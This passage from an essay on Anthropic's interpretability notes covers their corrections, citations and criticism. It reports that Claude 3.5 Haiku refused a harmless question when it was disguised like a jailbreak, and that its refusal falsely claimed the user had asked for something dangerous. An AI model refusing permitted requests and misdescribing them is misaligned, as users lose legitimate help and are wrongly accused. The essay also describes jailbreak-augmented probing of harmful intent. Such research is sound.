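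The hypothesis has been proposed, doubted, revived, strengthened and qualified over three years, on five pages. In a copy of the May 2023 issue archived on 21 March 2026, the original note has no correction notice. Someone who reads only that page will learn that toy models put patterns in superposition across heads, but not that the authors questioned this two months later. The July note refers to the May one, but the May page has no link to the July note. Anthropic evidently adds notices when it remembers to or thinks them necessary, so the absence of one doesn't show that a result still holds.

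### A refusal that the team could not explain

In the April 2025 issue, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku had refused a particular prompt. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.), which draws a graph of the features active on a prompt and how strongly each influences the others. *Circuit Tracing* had warned that the features capture only part of what the model does. The graphs represent the rest as error nodes, which have no interpretation, so if the path back from an answer leads to an error node, the explanation stops there.

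The prompt was a failed jailbreak that asked for dangerous instructions in a lightly disguised form, which Claude refused to give. Chen and Lindsey had planned to use it only as a comparison for a disguise that had partly worked. They assumed that Claude refused because it recognised a request for dangerous instructions, as it would if someone asked openly. But the graph contained no sign of this. The features for the dangerous topic led directly to features for harmful requests, and the words that made the request dangerous played almost no part.

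This implied that Claude would also refuse a harmless question on the same topic if the user disguised it in the same way. Chen and Lindsey tried this, and Claude refused with the same first sentence, which wrongly implied that the user had asked for something dangerous. Claude answered such a question when it was asked without the disguise. The researchers had not expected the disguise to make Claude more likely to refuse, and they could confirm that it did without looking inside the model.

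They could also explain the false accusation. Once Claude had begun a refusal, the sentence had to name something harmful, and Claude filled in something that fit the topic. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, Claude described the user's question correctly.

The method had led Chen and Lindsey to a real, testable discovery about Claude's behaviour, but they could not explain why Claude started to refuse. One feature for the topic seemed a possible cause, but it was more active on a harmless question that Claude answered. The other paths led mostly to error nodes. They speculated that the disguise resembled jailbreaks Claude had learned to refuse in training, but said they had no direct evidence for this.

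They also warned that some of their published examples were misleading. The examples made some features in the graph seem specific to the dangerous request, which contradicted the note's account. They came from an open-source dataset with too little variety. When the researchers wrote their own test prompts, one of these features was more active on an innocent username than on any of the published examples.

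That July, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled a different gap in the method. The earlier graphs showed that information had moved between tokens, but not why a head had attended to one token over another. For a multiple-choice question, a graph could show Claude copying the letter B from the list of options, but not why it chose B. The new method traced the choice to features that mark an answer as correct. The researchers then tried to find out how Claude had identified the correct answer, and again ran into error nodes. Their case studies did not include the refusal.

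## How the format compares with papers and forum posts, and how researchers received it

Anthropic could have submitted its notes to conferences, or posted them on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where many interpretability researchers share early work. Either choice would have changed who checked the results and how readers could respond.

| | Circuits Updates | Conference papers | Forum posts |
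|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Editing by a colleague | Review by outside researchers, usually anonymous | Feedback from anyone the author asks |
| Evidence expected | Sometimes one experiment or an untested idea | Enough to convince reviewers, usually with comparisons to other methods | No fixed standard |
| Can outsiders rerun it? | Often the method, on another model; rarely the findings about Claude's internals | Often, if the authors share code and use open models | As for papers |
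| Where replies appear | No comment section; an occasional edit or later note | Later papers; some conferences also publish the reviews | Comments under the post |
| Corrections | Edits and notices, some undated, some missing | A revised version or formal correction | Edits by the author; objections stay visible below |
| Citations | To a note, an issue or the whole team | To a standard entry in the proceedings | To a title and web address |

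One project appeared both on a forum and at a conference, and its conclusion changed between the early forum findings and the paper that followed a few months later. The researchers tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on a model's raw activations. Probes are simple classifiers that use activations to detect something about a text, such as its topic. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the later results as "substantially more negative". Promising results had misled the team several times, and SAEs lost their advantage whenever the team found a strong enough method to compare them with.

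*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, found that simpler methods could also do several jobs at which SAEs had looked promising, such as detecting poor-quality datasets. The researchers had found the stronger comparisons themselves, so the correction seems to have come less from peer review than from the effort of writing a rigorous paper. The Updates let researchers skip much of that effort.

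### Where academics can publish negative results

Methods that fail are hard to publish. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP blames this partly on the focus on benchmark scores in natural language processing (NLP), and warns that researchers waste time and energy on ideas that others have already tried. For its seventh edition, scheduled for October 2026 alongside the EMNLP conference, it accepted papers of up to four pages and one- or two-page abstracts of work published elsewhere. A failed method qualifies if many practitioners would think it reasonable to try, especially if the authors can suggest why it failed. The workshop also wants ablations showing that part of a published method contributes something different from what its inventors reported. That year it also invited authors to nominate the original positive paper, so that both sides could discuss the failure.

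ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* workshops aim to promote "slow science" and open discussion of surprising and negative results. The rules for the 2026 workshop, which concentrated on language models, are stricter than those for NLP. ICBINB, as the organisers abbreviate it, asked for four things:

1. a precisely stated problem;
2. a solution from earlier literature, with the reasons for expecting it to work;
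3. the negative outcome, with measurements, error bars and details of the data and computing budget;
4. an investigation of why the solution failed, and ideally an answer.

Reviewers and authors did not know each other's identities. Papers were limited to four pages, and a two-page format did not require all four elements. Authors could keep their paper out of the formal proceedings and submit a fuller version elsewhere. The previous year's workshop papers came out as a volume of *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* in August 2025, more than three months after the event.

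The criteria of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) allow negative results, though the journal does not specialise in them. Reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A method does not have to be new or outperform existing methods.

The February 2024 note on the tanh penalty would come close to meeting ICBINB's requirements, since it had a clear problem, a measured failure and a theory the team had tested. The March 2024 withdrawal of ghost grads would not, because Anthropic reported only that the method no longer gave a meaningful improvement. But the workshops are slower than the updates. Anthropic proposed and withdrew ghost grads within two months, while authors waited almost three months between the submission deadline and the workshop for ICBINB 2026, and nearly five for the NLP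 workshop.

### Google DeepMind's progress updates

The clearest sign that the format influenced another lab is the April 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which began by crediting Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" as the inspiration. The team also borrowed Anthropic's comparison of the updates to a colleague sharing work at a lab meeting, and warned that it expected to be wrong about some of the contents. It stated its confidence in each result where possible.

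Besides its tests of ghost grads, the update described a failed attempt to find an easier way of testing SAEs. Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't check whether an SAE has found them. The team therefore tried to compress Tracr models, small transformers that run a known program, so that their features would overlap. After various difficulties, it concluded that compressing them without changing the program might be very hard. It also tried a toy model from Anthropic's earlier work on superposition, but found it too simple to stand in for a language model.

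In March 2025 the team posted a much larger negative result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They reasoned that if SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads only a few features should not rely on misleading details of the training data, and so should work better on new prompts.

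They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and 4,046 training examples that mixed harmful requests with harmless instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also put some harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as asking only how many words it contained. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless framings that the probes had not seen in training.

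An ordinary linear probe, which reads all the activations, was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new data. A probe that read a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that read about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

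The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new ones.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best distinguished the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues before the main comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on them, so the cleaning made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

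After these results, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other topics, including models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues stressed that they would keep SAEs as a tool, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They said the probing results alone would not have justified the change, and pointed to parallel studies with similar findings. One of these, by Kantamneni and colleagues, is not fully independent of the DeepMind post, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

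Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, soon objected to the post in detail. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, so the experiment revealed more about the limits of interpretability than about SAEs. Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that if linear probes could find it, a clear gap still counted against SAEs. Nanda added that this was only one of many failures behind the change of direction. The DeepMind team had partly anticipated the objection, writing in the post that it had become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win this comparison.

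Marks copied the exchange from X to LessWrong, where readers can find it directly under the result. The Circuits Updates have no space for a debate like this. Later in the thread, Marks accepted that people who had expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model probably did have "a big update to make". A LessWrong curator promoted the post, praising it for reporting negative results and changing course without overstating the case.

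### Frequent features and the edit of 2 May 2025

In the same DeepMind post, Smith and colleagues proposed a way to remove features that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. The usual SAE sparsity penalty counts active features, so it depends only on their average frequency. With two features, the penalty is the same whether one is active on 40% of tokens and the other never, or each is active on 20%. Smith and colleagues added a term based on the square of each frequency, which is twice as large in the first case (0.16 against 0.08). This removed most of the very frequent features and reduced accuracy slightly.

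A commenter asked how the team knew that these features were not a real part of the model, and worried that splitting them up might raise interpretability scores while giving a less faithful picture. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that this was plausible, and that they were sharing an interesting idea, not a method they were sure was better.

Anthropic's own note on frequent features appeared about a month later, on 29 April 2025. On 2 May, Brian Chen and Josh Batson added the line thanking Nanda for pointing out two related papers.

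Both papers found that frequent SAE features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and are never active together. Chen and Batson measured the angles between their own features and found no such pairs. The closest candidates in meaning were a feature for words unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, but their cosine similarity was only −0.14, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Chen and Batson attributed the difference to their type of network, which represents steps in a computation, while an SAE represents activations at one point.

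Nanda's tip led to a better note within three days, faster than most journals could publish a correction. But readers see only the thanks and the revised text, while on a forum they could probably have read what Nanda wrote.

### How papers have used the notes

Papers cite the notes too, though a citation doesn't necessarily mean anyone has tested the claim. "Predicting Future Activations", from Anthropic's January 2024 issue, did get a proper test. In it, Adly Templeton and three colleagues suggested training a network like an SAE to predict activations later in the model, rather than reconstruct its input, so that it would imitate part of the model's computation. Two of their three versions produced interpretable features, but the team could not yet tell whether these were better or worse than an SAE's.

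Five months later, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed one of these versions in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Their transcoders imitate an MLP layer, the part of a language model that processes each token separately. They mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features and, without knowing which were which, judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least about as well as SAEs with the same number of active features.

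The January note had predicted that the main benefit would be easier circuit analysis, the tracing of how features influence one another. Dunefsky and colleagues worked out how. For two features at the same token, the earlier one's direct contribution to the later one is:

```
contribution = z × (d · e)
```

Here z is the earlier feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and e is the later feature's encoder weight vector. Only z depends on the prompt. If d · e is 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the later feature's encoder sum. With SAEs, the earlier feature affects the later one through the MLP layer's own neurons, which respond differently to different prompts, so there is no such fixed number.

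Dunefsky and colleagues describe transcoders as an idea that others had "proposed, but not explored", which slightly understates the note's work, since Anthropic had already trained some. They also thank Batson, who co-wrote the note, for a conversation that inspired their project, so the idea did not reach them only through the note. Anthropic later based *Circuit Tracing* on a version of transcoders that spans several layers.

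Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used part of Anthropic's April 2024 SAE recipe in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of more than 400 SAEs that took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They cite the recipe as a source for starting each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction, and note that their way of scaling the activations is similar. They don't report testing either choice. But they kept every decoder direction at length one, although Anthropic considered letting the lengths vary to be the recipe's most important change. Fixing the lengths matters less with Gemma Scope's sparsity penalty, which counts active features and so doesn't fall when their activations shrink.

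Lieberum and colleagues also cite the May 2023 note on attention head superposition, which has no correction notice about Anthropic's later doubts.

Shared terms, such as "dark matter", are not reliable evidence of influence. In Anthropic's July 2024 issue, Chris Olah used the phrase for features too rare for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find. An SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners. Olah concluded that there were probably at least a hundred times as many features still to find, and that researchers might be unable to find most of them.

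That October, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used the same phrase differently in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, for the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They do not cite Olah's note. They found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activations. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features and stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as SAEs grew, so larger SAEs may never remove it. The paper does not test Olah's estimate, because it measures how much of the activations SAEs miss, not how many rare features exist.

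Engels and colleagues tested an idea from Google DeepMind's April 2024 update, which was to keep an SAE's decoder but run a new search for the best active features on each input. DeepMind had shown an improvement only on a one-layer model. On much larger models, the search reduced unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly affected the error that the linear formula could not predict.

At least one paper influenced the Updates. In another note in the July 2024 issue, Olah credited earlier work by Engels and others with exposing unclear writing by Anthropic. The team's definition of a linear representation had mixed up the claim that each feature has a single direction with the claim that features combine by addition. Olah separated the two claims and admitted that in 2022 the team had promised an appendix on features with several dimensions but never published it.

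Researchers cite the updates inconsistently. Lieberum and colleagues list the April 2024 recipe under its title and five authors, while Engels and colleagues list a different note from that issue under the name of Anthropic's whole team. Anyone counting citations to the issue would have to search for both.

### Criticism and replies

Published criticism of the Updates themselves is scarce. Most named critics are concerned with Anthropic's papers and public statements, or with SAEs in general.

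Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers find it harder to build on SAEs trained on proprietary models, and named major papers from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. The same objection applies to many notes in the Updates. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, as Dunefsky and the Gemma Scope team did, and can test some claims about Claude's behaviour by prompting it. But they cannot inspect the features that Anthropic says explain the behaviour. DeepMind's forum post has a milder version of this problem. Its model and original SAEs are public, but part of its test data came from an internal chat dataset.

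In a LessWrong post about another negative result, David Udell criticised the confidence of Anthropic's claims. Udell's team had tried to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 Small by tracing how SAE features influenced one another. The most influential feature matched the word the model predicted in only two of five examples, and the features behind it made little sense. Udell complained that Anthropic had declared interpretability "an engineering problem" when researchers had fully explained almost no natural behaviour of a language model. But Udell acknowledges that Anthropic's later work with transcoders did fully explain some behaviours, such as how Claude adds two-digit numbers.

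The complaint fits Anthropic's publicity better than its Updates, where the team had left open whether features were real parts of a model.

Other criticism concerns the later methods. A February 2026 post listed on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, is titled "Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits". Anthropic had raised a related concern in August 2025 in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which RSS Parrot lists with the summary "When transcoders go awry".

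Few named critics seem to have objected to the lack of peer review, perhaps because the preface is so frank about it. According to the January 2024 update, Anthropic's full papers get some outside checks, and some of the comments published with them came from people who had reviewed early drafts. The notes normally get only an internal edit. A stronger concern is that other researchers will cite a tentative result without its caveats, as the study of vision models did with ghost grads. Anthropic asks readers not to treat the notes as mature papers, but readers who see only the citation won't see that request.

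No prominent critic seems to have accused Anthropic of choosing which failures to show, although the risk is obvious, because the company sells the models its team studies and outsiders cannot know how many failed experiments the team never wrote up. The team has, however, published results that weaken its own best-known work, including the finding that features from *Scaling Monosemanticity* were usually inactive on text about their supposed topics. University researchers also decide which failures to write up, and peer reviewers see only what authors submit. A public list of planned experiments would help in both cases, because readers could see which experiments never led to a published result.
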